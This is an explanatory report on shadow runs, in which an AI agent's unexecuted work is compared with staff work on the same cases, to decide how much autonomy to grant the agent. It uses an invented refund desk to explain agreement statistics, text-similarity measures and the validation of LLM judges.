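# Comparing an AI agent's shadow work with human work to decide how much autonomy to give it

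## What a shadow run is and what it is meant to decide

A shadow run is a trial in which an AI agent works on the same real cases as the people responsible for them, but nothing the agent produces takes effect. The staff work as usual, without seeing the agent's results, and someone later compares the two sets of work. An AI agent is software built on one or more AI models that can take steps in a working environment, such as looking up a record, filling in a form, sending a message or issuing a payment. Organisations use shadow runs when they are considering whether to let an agent do a piece of work with less supervision or none.

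This report's recurring example is an invented refund desk at an online shop. A customer writes that a pair of headphones stopped working after a week and asks for the money back. A clerk reads the file, which contains the order, the delivery record, the customer's message and perhaps a photograph, then approves or refuses the refund and writes to the customer. During a shadow run, the shop's system also passes a copy of the file to the agent, which makes its own decision and writes its own letter. The agent's decision and letter are called the draft, and the clerk's are called the human submission. The system stores the two together and records which version of the agent made the draft. The customer receives only the clerk's letter and is not told about the agent's.

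Preventing the agent's draft from taking effect requires some engineering. If the agent can issue refunds, someone has to cut its connection to the payment system or replace it with a dummy that records the attempted payment without making it. The agent can usually still look things up, since that does little harm. The research car in *EDGAR* (2023) has the same arrangement in hardware. In one of its driving modes, the sensors and computers run and the software can operate in "ghost mode", but it is electronically separated from the parts that move the car.

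Work that takes several steps is harder to shadow than a single decision. If the agent would have asked the customer for a photograph, its question is never sent, and any reply from the customer answers whatever the clerk asked instead. The two outputs are comparable only up to the first point where the agent and clerk would have acted differently, because after that the agent is working on a case shaped by the clerk's actions.

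### Four arrangements that look alike

Four ways of trying out an agent are easy to confuse because in each one an agent and a person handle the same case. They differ in when the person does the work and whether the person has already seen the agent's version.

Replay takes the least effort of any kind of shadow run. The team gives the agent closed cases from the archive and compares its drafts with what the staff did at the time. Thousands of old refund requests might take an afternoon. If the records predate the agent, the human work is fully independent of it, because the staff had no drafts to see. Later records can lose that independence without anyone noticing. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a working customer-support system scored partly by replay, which measured how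 often the model's predicted next step matched the logged one. A model trained on operators' logs matched on 65% of steps, against 33% for the best general-purpose model working from instructions alone. But the test sessions came from periods when the software was already suggesting steps to operators or carrying them out, so the record was not wholly independent of it.

Replay also tests the agent on old cases, which may differ from current ones. The shop may have added a product line since, or a supplier's chargers may have started failing last month. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026) recommends a live stage because live data reflect the current mix of cases and workplace conditions, which archived data may miss. *TRIAGE*, a work on assessing clinical AI models, warns that tests on stored data can substantially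 overestimate how reliable a system will be amid interruptions, time pressure and incomplete information. The team also has to cut each old file back to what the clerk could see when deciding, because a later note such as "customer complained, refund paid" would reveal the answer to the agent.

A live shadow run, like the one at the refund desk above, uses new cases as they come in and hides the agent's draft from the clerk. The clerk's submission is independent as long as the draft stays hidden. The shop gets pairs of outputs on current cases, along with practical information that replay cannot supply, such as whether the file reaches the agent in time, whether the records it needs are there, and how often it breaks down. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists the equivalents for hospitals, including data security, the choice of thresholds and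 the fit with existing routines. A live run is slower than replay because cases arrive at their own pace. Even a long run gives no evidence about what happens when the agent's actions take effect, because none of them do. For that evidence, *TRIAGE* relies on interventional studies, which measure how a system's output changes clinicians' decisions, later tests and patient outcomes.

The shadow run ends once the agent's draft appears on the clerk's screen. The clerk now reads the letter, makes any needed changes and sends it, an arrangement often called a copilot. This produces a record of edits and of drafts sent unchanged, and each correction comes from someone with the case in front of them and a customer waiting. It also helps when two different steps are both fine, which replay handles badly because a step that differs from the log counts as a miss. Partly for this reason, Borovkov and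 colleagues tracked how often operators accepted a suggestion.

However, the letter that goes out is no longer the clerk's independent work. A clerk who would have written something else may accept a passable draft, and how strongly a visible draft influences people needs separate evidence. Acceptance rates can also understate how good the drafts are. When Borovkov and colleagues examined 9,370 rejected suggestions, they estimated from samples that 37% of the rejections were due to operators' preferences or optional steps. An acceptance rate therefore measures something different from an agreement rate, even when the two figures are the same.

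The last arrangement is approval, in which the agent prepares the whole action and waits for a person to approve it. For example, the clerk sees a proposed refund with a letter attached and presses a button, and the agent then pays the refund and sends the letter. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combines a survey with interviews of teams that run agents, found this pattern in use, with agents suggesting actions and experts approving their execution. In the survey, 74% relied on people to check the output. Because the clerk writes nothing, there is no human submission to compare with the agent's work. The evidence consists of approvals, refusals and the real consequences of what the agent proposed, which the earlier arrangements lack or have only in part. Approvals are weak evidence on their own. As Weber and Taneja point out in *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a low rate of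 corrections can come from a competent agent or from a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully. They advise occasionally adding test cases to the queue to see whether the reviewer is still paying attention.

An organisation can go through all four stages in order, though many will skip one. Borovkov and colleagues went straight from logged sessions to suggestions on operators' screens, with no silent live stage between them. This was fast (a new process reached partial automation within two weeks), but the live feedback on their model came from people who had already seen its suggestions. They partly made up for this with controlled comparisons against ordinary human handling.

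### Silent trials and shadow driving

Shadow runs predate current AI agents. Hospitals call them silent trials, and McCradden and colleagues also list the names "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation". In a silent trial, staff connect an AI system to the systems it would eventually work in, without letting it affect anyone's care. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) places this stage between the development of a model and a clinical study in which the model influences treatment. In the paper's trial of a model that reads infants' kidney scans, clinicians treated patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions. According to Longo and colleagues, ethics boards can typically give the silent stage an expedited review, whereas a system whose output informs treatment goes before the full board.

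Shadow runs have few rules, although much depends on them. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on an international review of silent trials, which are shadow runs of medical AI. The researchers found no formal guidelines and wide variation in method, and some trials measured things of no use to clinicians. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review of the field, also describes the silent phase as not yet standardised.

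Makers of driving software use the same idea under the name "shadow mode". Tesla announced its version in October 2016. Ubergizmo's *tesla autopilot mode runs in shadow mode* (2016) says the purpose is to count the software's false positives and negatives, for instance by checking after a crash whether the software would have avoided it. In a letter to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International published in February 2018, Tesla said it ran features in the background of customers' cars without controlling the cars, so that it could compare the features with its existing driver assistance and with "how drivers actually drive".

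These two traditions check the software against different things. A hospital can often wait and see what happened to the patient. When a drive ends without a crash, there is little to check the software against except the driver's behaviour. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes shadow mode as virtual testing that takes its training signal from the real surroundings and the human driver's decisions. An office agent's situation is usually closer to the car's. Some refund decisions are later shown to be right or wrong, for example when a missing parcel turns up at the depot, but most are not, so the clerk's decision becomes the standard more or less by default.

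### Tiers of permission

A shadow run ends with a decision about how much the agent is permitted to do on its own. An autonomy tier is a defined level of permission, and moving an agent to a higher tier is a promotion. The refund desk could use three tiers: the agent only drafts, the agent acts after a clerk approves, or the agent acts alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces longer scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, by way of the car industry's levels of automated driving.

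*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At the second, a collaborator shares the planning and execution with the agent and can take over at any time. At the third, a consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. At the fourth, an approver steps in only when a situation needs approval, and at the highest, an observer can only monitor.

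Feng and colleagues also argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent is able to do. A very capable agent can sit at a low level because its developers require it to consult the user before every action, and a less capable one can run unattended on a simple, narrow task. If they are right, as seems likely, no score from a shadow run can settle by itself how much autonomy to give an agent. The score is evidence about the quality of the agent's drafts, but someone still has to weigh how much harm a mistake would do, who would bear it, and whether anyone could undo it.

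For the same reason, an agent can only be ready for a stated kind of work at a stated tier. In Borovkov and colleagues' system, operators accepted between 85% and 92% of suggestions to click a control, close a chat or transfer it, but only 51% of suggested messages to customers, so an average over all suggestions would not describe any one type. Weber and Taneja's scheme, a company proposal supported by a small pilot, gives an agent a separate tier for each skill. Each promotion needs evidence and a person's recorded authorisation, under written conditions.

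For the refund desk, a shadow run could support or undermine, for example, the claim that the agent is ready to approve refunds alone on unopened goods that have already come back to the warehouse. That claim leaves open whether the agent is ready to handle reports of missing parcels, some of which will be false, or refusals, where the letter has to explain bad news to someone who may be in the right. The shop might let the agent decide simple cases and have clerks keep writing the refusals. The same drafts could also justify one tier of autonomy but not the next, because a clerk who approves each refund may catch a bad one, whereas the customer may be the first to notice if the agent acts alone.

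When the shop finishes its shadow run, it has a large file of agent drafts paired with human submissions, some matching and some not. People disagree about how to use such a file to decide how much autonomy to give the agent. Some would promote the agent once its agreement rate is high enough, meaning the share of cases in which the draft and the human submission count as the same under a stated rule. Others reply that two clerks working separately would not always match either, and would ask whether the agent agrees with the clerks as well as the clerks agree with one another. Still others would have a qualified judge assess the work itself instead of its resemblance to the clerk's, because a draft can be better than the clerk's letter, or can match it when both are wrong.

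## Scoring agreement on decisions

A refund decision is the easiest part of the shop's file to score, because it takes one of two values and anyone can see whether the draft and the human submission match. Suppose the shadow run covered 1,000 requests, with these results:

| | Agent approves | Agent refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk approves | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Clerk refuses | 30 | 20 | 50 |
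| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call the agreement rate raw or observed agreement. Call it A:

A = (920 + 20) / 1,000 = 0.94

An agent that approved every request without reading it would have scored 95%, which is higher than the 94% observed, because the clerks approved 950 of the 1,000 requests. Agreement has a high minimum when both raters usually give the same answer. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, show that two raters who each give the common answer 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of cases, even if their rare answers never coincide. At the refund desk, the clerk and the agent each refuse 5% of requests, so A could not have fallen below 90%.

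### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen proposed the usual remedy in 1960. His kappa (written κ) is the best-known measure of chance-corrected agreement, meaning agreement beyond what two parties with the same habits would reach by luck. It compares A with the rate at which the two would match if each kept its own approval rate but paid no attention to what was in the file. Call that chance rate C:

C = h × g + (1 − h) × (1 − g)

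κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here h is the share of requests the human approves and g is the share the agent approves. The product h × g is how often both would approve by chance, and the other product is how often both would refuse by chance. With more than two possible answers, C is the sum of one such product for each answer. Kappa is 1 when the two match on every case, 0 when they match as often as chance would produce, and negative when they match less often.

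For the refund table, h and g are both 0.95, so C = 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905 and κ = 0.035 / 0.095 = 0.37. Chance would be expected to produce 905 matches. The agent produced 940, which is 35 of the 95 possible matches above chance. For the agent that approves everything, g is 1, C is 0.95, and κ is 0.

Kappa depends on how common each answer is, as well as on how well the two parties judge. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives an equation for the effect. Two judges who each decide correctly on 95% of the requests that deserve refusal and 95% of those that don't, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on 90.5% of requests whatever the mix. By Gwet's equation, their kappa is 0.81 if half the requests deserve refusal, but 0.45 if only 5% do. So if the agent's kappa is lower on a queue of unopened returns than on a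 queue of doubtful claims, the shop cannot conclude from that alone that the agent is worse at the returns.

### Gwet's AC1 and a different idea of chance

Kilem Gwet designed another coefficient, AC1, to stay stable when one answer dominates. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that each rater knows the right answer to some cases and tosses a fair coin on the rest. A match counts as luck only if at least one rater tossed a coin, and a coin matches the other rater's answer half the time. Nobody can see which answers were coin tosses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the answers split. Coin tosses tend to split evenly, so a more lopsided split suggests less guessing.

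m = (h + g) / 2

G = ½ × 4m(1 − m) = 2m(1 − m)

AC1 = (A − G) / (1 − G)

Here m is the average share of approvals, 4m(1 − m) is the estimated share of cases where someone guessed, and G is the resulting rate of lucky matches. With q possible answers, G is the sum of m(k) × (1 − m(k)) over all answers, divided by q − 1, where m(k) is the average share of answer k. At the refund desk m is 0.95. By this estimate, someone guessed on 19% of the requests, and half of those matched by luck. G is therefore 0.095, and AC1 is 0.845 / 0.905, or 0.93.

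So the same 1,000 decisions give 0.37 or 0.93, depending on whether the agreement expected by chance is 90.5% or 9.5%. These percentages add up to 100 because, as Vach and Gerke point out, G equals the rate at which two independent parties with the same approval rate would disagree. As one answer becomes more common, expected agreement rises towards 1 and expected disagreement falls towards 0, so for a fixed agreement rate, kappa falls and AC1 rises.

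Gwet objects that kappa treats every match as a possible accident, which is a fair complaint about most of the 920 shared approvals. If a clerk and an agent both refund a customer who sent a receipt and a photograph of broken headphones, they have probably both read the file. In Gwet's simulations, with the common answer correct in 95% of cases, kappa was between 32% and 60% below the true reliability, while AC1 was never more than about 2% below it. But Vach and Gerke reply that Gwet defined "true reliability" using the same random-guessing model from which he derived AC1, so AC1 was bound to come closer. They also show that AC1 can be high when agreement is poor. In their example, two raters agree on 80% of cases, the lowest rate possible given how often each rater gives each answer, yet AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

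Gwet's model assumes that an unsure rater flips a coin, which is doubtful for a shadow run. An agent that cannot tell whether a claim is valid will probably give the usual answer and approve it, rather than refuse half the time. If it does, its guesses will match the clerk's decision on about 95% of such requests, not the 50% that AC1 assumes. The effect shows up in the agent that approves everything, whose AC1 is 0.95, slightly higher than that of the agent that found 20 of the refusals. Kappa is a better fit for the shop, which wants to know whether the agent can tell a request it should refuse from one it should pay.

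Much recent work with language models instead treats a low kappa as misleading when nearly all the labels are the same. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026), which compares a model's judgments of search results with people's, relies mainly on AC1 because kappa fell towards zero in groups of results with nearly uniform labels. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.000 on some sets where one annotator gave the dominant answer every time, and treats this as a distortion. Whether the zero is a distortion depends on the purpose. It is a poor measure of how careful two people were in checking labels that are nearly all correct, but it is accurate if the question is whether an agent can be trusted to refuse, because the decisions being scored provide no evidence that it can.

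*ragR* (2026) notes that kappa is undefined when both parties give the same single answer to every case, because the formula divides zero by zero. A queue of unopened returns might well contain no refusals. AC1 would then be 1, but the shop would have learned nothing about how the agent handles claims it should refuse. Another measure, PABAK, fixes chance agreement at one half. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) gives its formula as 2A − 1 for two answers, where A is raw agreement. PABAK is therefore raw agreement on a different scale, and it is 0.88 for the refund agent and 0.90 for the one that approves everything.

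### The errors behind the figure

The refund agent matched only 20 of the clerks' 50 refusals. It would have paid the other 30 refunds that the clerks refused. It would also have refused 30 customers whom the clerks refunded, which is a different kind of mistake because customers usually complain about a refusal but not about an overpayment.

A third agent shows more clearly how much the summary figures leave out. Suppose a cautious agent refuses all 50 requests that the clerks refused, but also 60 that they approved.

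| | Refund agent | Approves everything | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 94% | 95% | 94% |
| Kappa | 0.37 | 0 | 0.60 |
| AC1 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Clerks' refusals that the agent approved | 30 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Clerks' approvals that the agent refused | 30 of 950 | 0 of 950 | 60 of 950 |
| Agreement on refusals | 40% | 0% | 62.5% |

Raw agreement and AC1 are nearly the same for all three. Kappa separates them better, but it does not show that the cautious agent never overpaid. The last row gives agreement per category. For refusals, this is twice the number of shared refusals divided by the clerk's refusals plus the agent's. The refund agent scores 40 / 100, or 40%, on refusals and 97% on approvals. This gap suggests that its success lies almost entirely in approvals, the easy category.

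Agreement per category, like all the coefficients above, doesn't show the direction of disagreements, because the formulas treat the two parties alike. With 920 shared approvals, 20 shared refusals and 60 disagreements split 50 to 10, every figure is the same whether the agent approved 50 payments the clerk refused and refused 10 the clerk approved, or the reverse. Only the full table, with the clerk's decisions in the rows and the agent's in the columns, shows which.

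Çetin and Danış (2026), in *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, found the same pattern among people. Three emergency physicians separately reviewed the records of 117 patients and decided whether each patient's urinary catheter had a valid reason. The most senior physician found 10 catheters without one. The first colleague agreed with the senior physician on 108 patients (92.3%) but flagged only one of those 10 catheters. The second agreed on 97 patients (82.9%), flagging all 10 and 20 others. The first colleague scores higher on raw agreement and AC1 (0.916 against 0.761), while the second scores higher on kappa (0.426 against 0.169) and on agreement about the rare verdict that a catheter had no valid reason (50.0% against 18.2%). Çetin and Danış stress that the senior physician's view was itself a judgment, so these figures show who was stricter but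 not who was right.

They also asked each physician to tick the reasons that applied, which helped show why their verdicts differed. One physician ticked a nerve-related bladder disorder for 44 patients, another for none and the senior one for 6. The form named stroke as an example cause, and stroke was the most common diagnosis in the group, so most likely one physician took a stroke to be enough while the others wanted evidence of a bladder problem. A refund desk could learn as much by having the clerk and the agent each record a reason with every decision. If most of the 30 overpayments involved items returned after the deadline, the shop could clarify its rule on late returns or withhold those requests from the agent.

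People who screen research papers for literature reviews already report wrongly discarded papers separately from wrongly kept ones. Discarding a relevant paper is the worse error, because a later reading will usually catch an irrelevant one that was kept. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 to measure agreement but separately reports "lost evidence", the number and percentage of relevant papers that a model wrongly discarded, because two models with similar overall scores can differ a good deal in how much they lose. The equivalent figure for the refund desk is 30 of 50, or 60%, and it belongs beside the agreement rate in any report on the shadow run.

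### Several clerks, missing judgments and ordered grades

The formulas so far need two parties who have both judged every case. A real shop might have three clerks, each of whom saw only some of the requests. Krippendorff's alpha covers that situation, and *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2011) works through the calculation from two observers up to any number of them with gaps in the data. Alpha starts from disagreement:

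α = 1 − D / E

D = sum over all cases u of t(u) × d(u), divided by n

For each case u, t(u) is the number of people or systems that judged it, and d(u) is the share of pairs among those judgments that differ. If two clerks approve a request and a third refuses it, two of the three pairs differ and d(u) is 2/3. E is the share of differing pairs when all n judgments are pooled across cases, which is the disagreement expected if the judgments were shuffled among the cases. A case with only one judgment has no pairs and is left out of both D and E. For the refund table, D is 0.06, E is 0.095 and alpha is 0.37, which matches kappa to two decimals because the clerks and the agent refuse equally often.

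Alpha calculated over three clerks and one agent mostly describes the clerks, because half of the six pairs don't include the agent. If the clerks agree closely, alpha can look respectable even when the agent is poor. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by comparing alpha for an all-human panel with alpha after a model replaces one member. This method belongs with the case for using human-human agreement as the yardstick.

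Grades need another adjustment. If clerks can award no refund, half or the full amount, then half against full is a smaller disagreement than nothing against full, and plain kappa counts the two as equally wrong. Quadratic weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

w(i, j) = 1 − (i − j)² / (q − 1)²

A′ = sum of w(i, j) × p(i, j)

C′ = sum of w(i, j) × h(i) × g(j)

quadratic weighted κ = (A′ − C′) / (1 − C′)

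Both sums run over every pair of grades. There are q grades, and p(i, j) is the share of cases in which the clerk gives grade i and the agent gives grade j. Overall, h(i) is how often the clerk gives grade i, and g(j) is how often the agent gives grade j. The weight w is the credit for each pair. With three grades, an exact match gets a credit of 1, a one-step miss gets 0.75 and a two-step miss gets 0. Linear weights, which *ragR* uses, would give the one-step miss 0.5.

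The choice of weights can greatly change the result. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) reprints the diagnoses that two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, made from the records of 149 Winnipeg patients. Each classed the patient as a certain, probable, possible or doubtful case of multiple sclerosis. They chose the same class for 64 patients, or 43%. Plain kappa for that table is 0.21 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.52, largely because 64 of the 85 disagreements were a single step apart. But those small disagreements leaned one way. The Winnipeg neurologist called 33 patients certain whom the New Orleans neurologist called probable, and the reverse happened only 5 times. Quadratic weights give only a small penalty to an agent that is regularly one grade too generous, which could be expensive at a refund desk, so graded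 decisions need the full table too.

### The verbal bands

The labels people attach to kappa values also come from Landis and Koch's paper. Values below 0 are "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". They offered these labels for discussing the neurologists' diagnoses and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". Many fields now customarily use the labels as a pass mark, and researchers also apply them to other coefficients. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), for instance, cites Landis and Koch when it describes an overall AC1 of 0.879 as substantial to near-perfect. Vach and Gerke argue against applying the bands to AC1 because it is usually higher than kappa on the same data, often by a wide margin. By these bands, the refund agent's agreement is "fair" on kappa and "almost perfect" on AC1.

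The bands would not be a sound threshold for promotion even if they were applied only to kappa. The two judges who were right 95% of the time would be rated "almost perfect" on a balanced queue and "moderate" on one where refusals were rare, although their judgment was the same on both. The bands also don't reflect how serious a mistake would be. The teaching page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives the sensible answer that how large kappa should be depends on how the assessment will be used. A "fair" agent might be acceptable for sorting requests into queues that a clerk then checks, while an agent in the top band might be unfit to issue large refunds alone.

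A shop can use the table to set a threshold. It might require the agent to approve no more than 2 in every 100 requests that clerks refuse, and to refuse no more than 5 in every 100 that they approve. The refund agent meets the limit on wrongful refusals, at 30 in 950, but its overpayment rate is 30 times the limit. The shop can set both limits separately for each tier, with a looser limit on overpayment where a clerk still approves every payment. To be confident that an agent met the 2-in-100 limit, the shop would need far more than 50 requests that clerks refused.

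## Scoring agreement on text, code and sequences of actions

The letter to the owner of the broken headphones is harder to score than the decision behind it. Two good letters are almost never identical, so counting exact matches would put agreement near zero however good the agent was. The shop needs a rule for when two different outputs count as the same, and the agreement rate depends heavily on that rule. The rules that take the least work compare characters, and those that take the most compare the effects the letter, program or series of actions would have, which are usually what the shop cares about.

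### The words of a letter

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Dividing by the length of the longer text allows for the fact that long letters have more room to differ:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

If the clerk writes "We have approved your refund." and the agent writes "We have not approved your refund.", the agent's sentence differs only by four inserted characters, "not" and a space. It has 33 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 4/33, or 88%, although the two sentences have opposite meanings.

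Counting shared words doesn't help. ROUGE-1, one of a family of measures that researchers use to score summaries, is based on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's words that also appear in the clerk's text, here 5 of 6. Recall is the share of the clerk's words that also appear in the agent's text, here 5 of 5. The two are usually combined as F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts, here 10/11, or 0.91. ROUGE-L, one of the measures in *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026), uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and also gives 0.91.

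BLEU, which comes from machine translation, calculates the share of the agent's one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that also appear in the clerk's sentence, then takes the fourth root of the product of those shares. The agent's sentence scores 5/6, 3/5, 1/4 and 0/3, so its BLEU is zero unless the software adds a small correction. "We have now approved your refund.", which agrees with the clerk, would get the same four scores as the agent's refusal, so the zero does not show that the agent disagreed with the clerk.

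Accurate paraphrases score poorly. "You will get your money back." shares only the word "your" with the clerk's sentence, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.18 and its edit similarity is well under one half. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives a similar example from question answering, where "The early Polish state" and "Poland" refer to the same thing in context but have a word-overlap score of 0%.

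These measures are still useful where the clerk and the agent start from the same template. Edit distance roughly shows how much a clerk would have to retype, and the few words that differ are easy to extract and read. The measures are unsafe as a rule for deciding whether two texts agree, because no threshold would accept a text that differs only by "now" and reject one that differs only by "not".

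Embedding similarity is meant to get closer to meaning. A language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, arranged so that texts with related content get similar lists. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, a and b:

cosine similarity = (sum of a(i) × b(i)) / (length of a × length of b)

Here the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A score near 1 means that the lists point in almost the same direction. This method can match "money back" with "refund", which word overlap cannot. But an approval and a refusal of the same refund differ by little more than one small word, so they may also score close to 1.

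Before relying on its chosen measure, the shop could test it on 50 of the clerks' letters, using three versions of each: one that a colleague has reworded without changing the message, one with the decision reversed, and one with the wrong amount. If the measure doesn't reliably score the reworded version above the other two, the shop can't use it to tell which drafts agree with the clerk.

### Forms and records

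Much office work ends in a filled-in form, which is easier to compare because each field has its own meaning. The shop first puts values into a common format, so that "14/03/2026" and "14 March 2026" are the same date, and then sets a rule for each field. Order numbers have to match exactly. Two estimates of the return postage might count as matching if they are within 50 pence of each other. The shop should set each tolerance before looking at the results, based on how large a difference between two clerks it would ignore.

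Agreement looks better when measured by field than by whole record. If a form has ten fields, the agent matches the clerk on 98% of entries in each, and the mismatches are independent, only about 82% of forms match completely. The whole-form figure is the relevant one if a single wrong field sends the refund to the wrong place. Fields that are usually blank inflate agreement, as rare refusals do for decisions, because two blanks count as a match. The shop should report agreement on a "bank account" field separately for forms where the clerk or the agent filled it in.

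Lists again need both precision and recall. Suppose a customer sends back part of a large order. The clerk lists four items to refund, the agent lists five, and three items appear on both lists. The agent's precision is 3/5 and its recall is 3/4. Low precision means the agent would refund items the clerk excluded, and low recall means it would miss items the clerk refunded. F1 would combine the two into 0.67, which doesn't show how much of the error comes from extra items and how much from missing ones.

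The same method works for the most important parts of a letter. The shop can extract the decision, the amount, the deadline and what the customer has to do next, and compare them as fields, so "approved" and "not approved" count as a mismatch. The explanation and the tone don't fit into fields, so this method can't compare them.

### A language model as judge

A language model can read both letters and decide whether they mean the same thing. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* uses a model as the judge because a model can recognise the same answer in different words.

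It is better to ask the judge what would change for the customer: "If the customer received letter B instead of letter A, would they be told a different decision, amount, deadline or next step? Does either letter make a promise or a factual claim that the other doesn't?" Asking "How similar are these two letters?" tends to produce a judgment about style. The judge should list the differences before giving its verdict, so that a person can check them.

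A rubric defines what each score means. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the judge gives an answer 0 if it doesn't align with the reference, 2 if it aligns partly and 4 if it aligns exactly. The judge scores each pair twice, with the two texts in a different order each time, and the final score is the average divided by 4. A single score is too coarse for a refund letter, because "partly" would cover both a wrong amount and a missing apology. The shop would learn more from separate yes-or-no answers on the decision, the amount, the instructions and any promises.

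*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) includes a prompt for having a model compare an agent's code change with a developer's and sort any differences into categories, such as missing functionality or different handling of unusual inputs. The prompt also includes an instruction to assume that the developer's version is correct. A team that copied this instruction would count every difference as the agent's mistake, even though the comparison alone can't show who was right.

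*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) lists earlier findings that model judges favour longer responses, mark too leniently, and are influenced by the order of the texts, sentiment and signs of authority. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), most disagreements between a judge and people came from superficial keyword matching or excessive leniency. Keyword matching also made word overlap useless for the refund letter, so replacing ROUGE with a model doesn't automatically remove that fault.

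Leniency matters most in a shadow run because it raises the agreement rate. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge suggestions for improving software interfaces and found a false-positive rate of 0.43, meaning that the model gave a positive verdict in 43% of cases where people's verdict was negative. Suppose a judge with that rate and no other errors compared 1,000 pairs of letters, 100 of which differed. It would pass 43 of those 100, so measured agreement would be 94.3% instead of 90%. Adding one sentence that told the model to judge conservatively raised its kappa with the majority of human raters from 0.40 to 0.48, and switching to the newer GPT-5.5 gave 0.591. Changing the prompt or the judge can therefore change the measured agreement even when the agent stays the same. A small judge can also be too strict.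 *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* compared a small judge with a much larger one and found an average difference of only 1.4%, but where they differed, the small one was usually stricter and rejected less obvious rewordings.

Information in the prompt can also sway the judge's verdict. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested LLM judges that decide whether two database entries describe the same thing. When the prompt revealed the correct label, the judges' scores correlated well with people's on pairs that didn't match (0.78 to 0.87) but poorly on pairs that did (0.23 to 0.41). Some of that gap may arise because people gave matching pairs 9.8 on average, which leaves little variation to correlate with. Even so, the risk is easy to avoid by not telling the judge which letter came from the clerk or whether the two decisions had already matched.

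The shop has to check the judge against people on its own letters. Two staff members could separately answer the judge's questions for a sample of pairs, and the shop could tabulate the judge's answers against theirs, as it did for refund decisions. The sample needs plenty of pairs that differ, including some with deliberately reversed decisions, because otherwise a judge that always answered "same" would do well. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were often enough for their test of whether a model can stand in for one human rater. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. The result depended mainly on the task, so a judge that works well on product reviews may fail on refund letters.

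Even a judge that passes may be reliable only on average. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) checked a model that scored how closely five answers to the same question agreed in meaning. On 100 such sets, the model matched the score two experts had agreed on in 66% of cases and came within one point in 91% (quadratic weighted kappa 0.79). That is good enough for comparing two agents over hundreds of cases, but less reassuring if the shop wants to know whether one particular letter was right.

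Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Customers in Distress*, show where such a judge is likely to fail. They built an agent for the bank NatWest that talks to customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments and decides which team should handle the case. Bank experts and GPT-4.1 answered the same kind of yes-or-no questions about the agent's conversations. Their ratings matched 76% (79% elsewhere in the paper) to 92% of the time on objective criteria (whether the agent followed the rules, got facts right, kept to relevant matters and summarised the case accurately). They matched only about 60% of the time on empathy and on how frustrating the conversation might be.

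These are raw agreement figures from internal testing, and Atreya and colleagues don't say how many conversations both the experts and the model rated. If both answered yes 80% of the time, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, so 60% may be no better than chance. The model also rated the quality of one conversation at a time rather than comparing it with a person's. Still, the gap between the two kinds of criteria is plausible, and the bank's team concluded that people may need to check emotionally delicate cases. A refund desk could likewise let a model compare amounts and deadlines but ask staff whether a refusal letter was kind. Judging which of two letters is better is a separate task for experts who don't know who wrote each one.

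### Code

Suppose the shop also runs an agent in shadow on the software that calculates refunds. A developer and the agent each fix the same fault, and the team compares their patches (the sets of changes each made to the program). The team can also run both versions and see what happens, which it can't do with letters.

Many teams compare the text first because this doesn't require a working copy of the software. Exact matches are rare. In *XAgent* (2026), 8.3% of the agent's patches were identical to the developers', ignoring comments and blank lines, and most of those were edits of one or two lines. *AgenticRepair* (2026) reports that none of an agent's 298 patches for security faults was identical to the reference patch. On average, 12% of the lines changed in either patch were changed in both, compared with 58% of the files, so the agent often edited the right files but made different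 changes.

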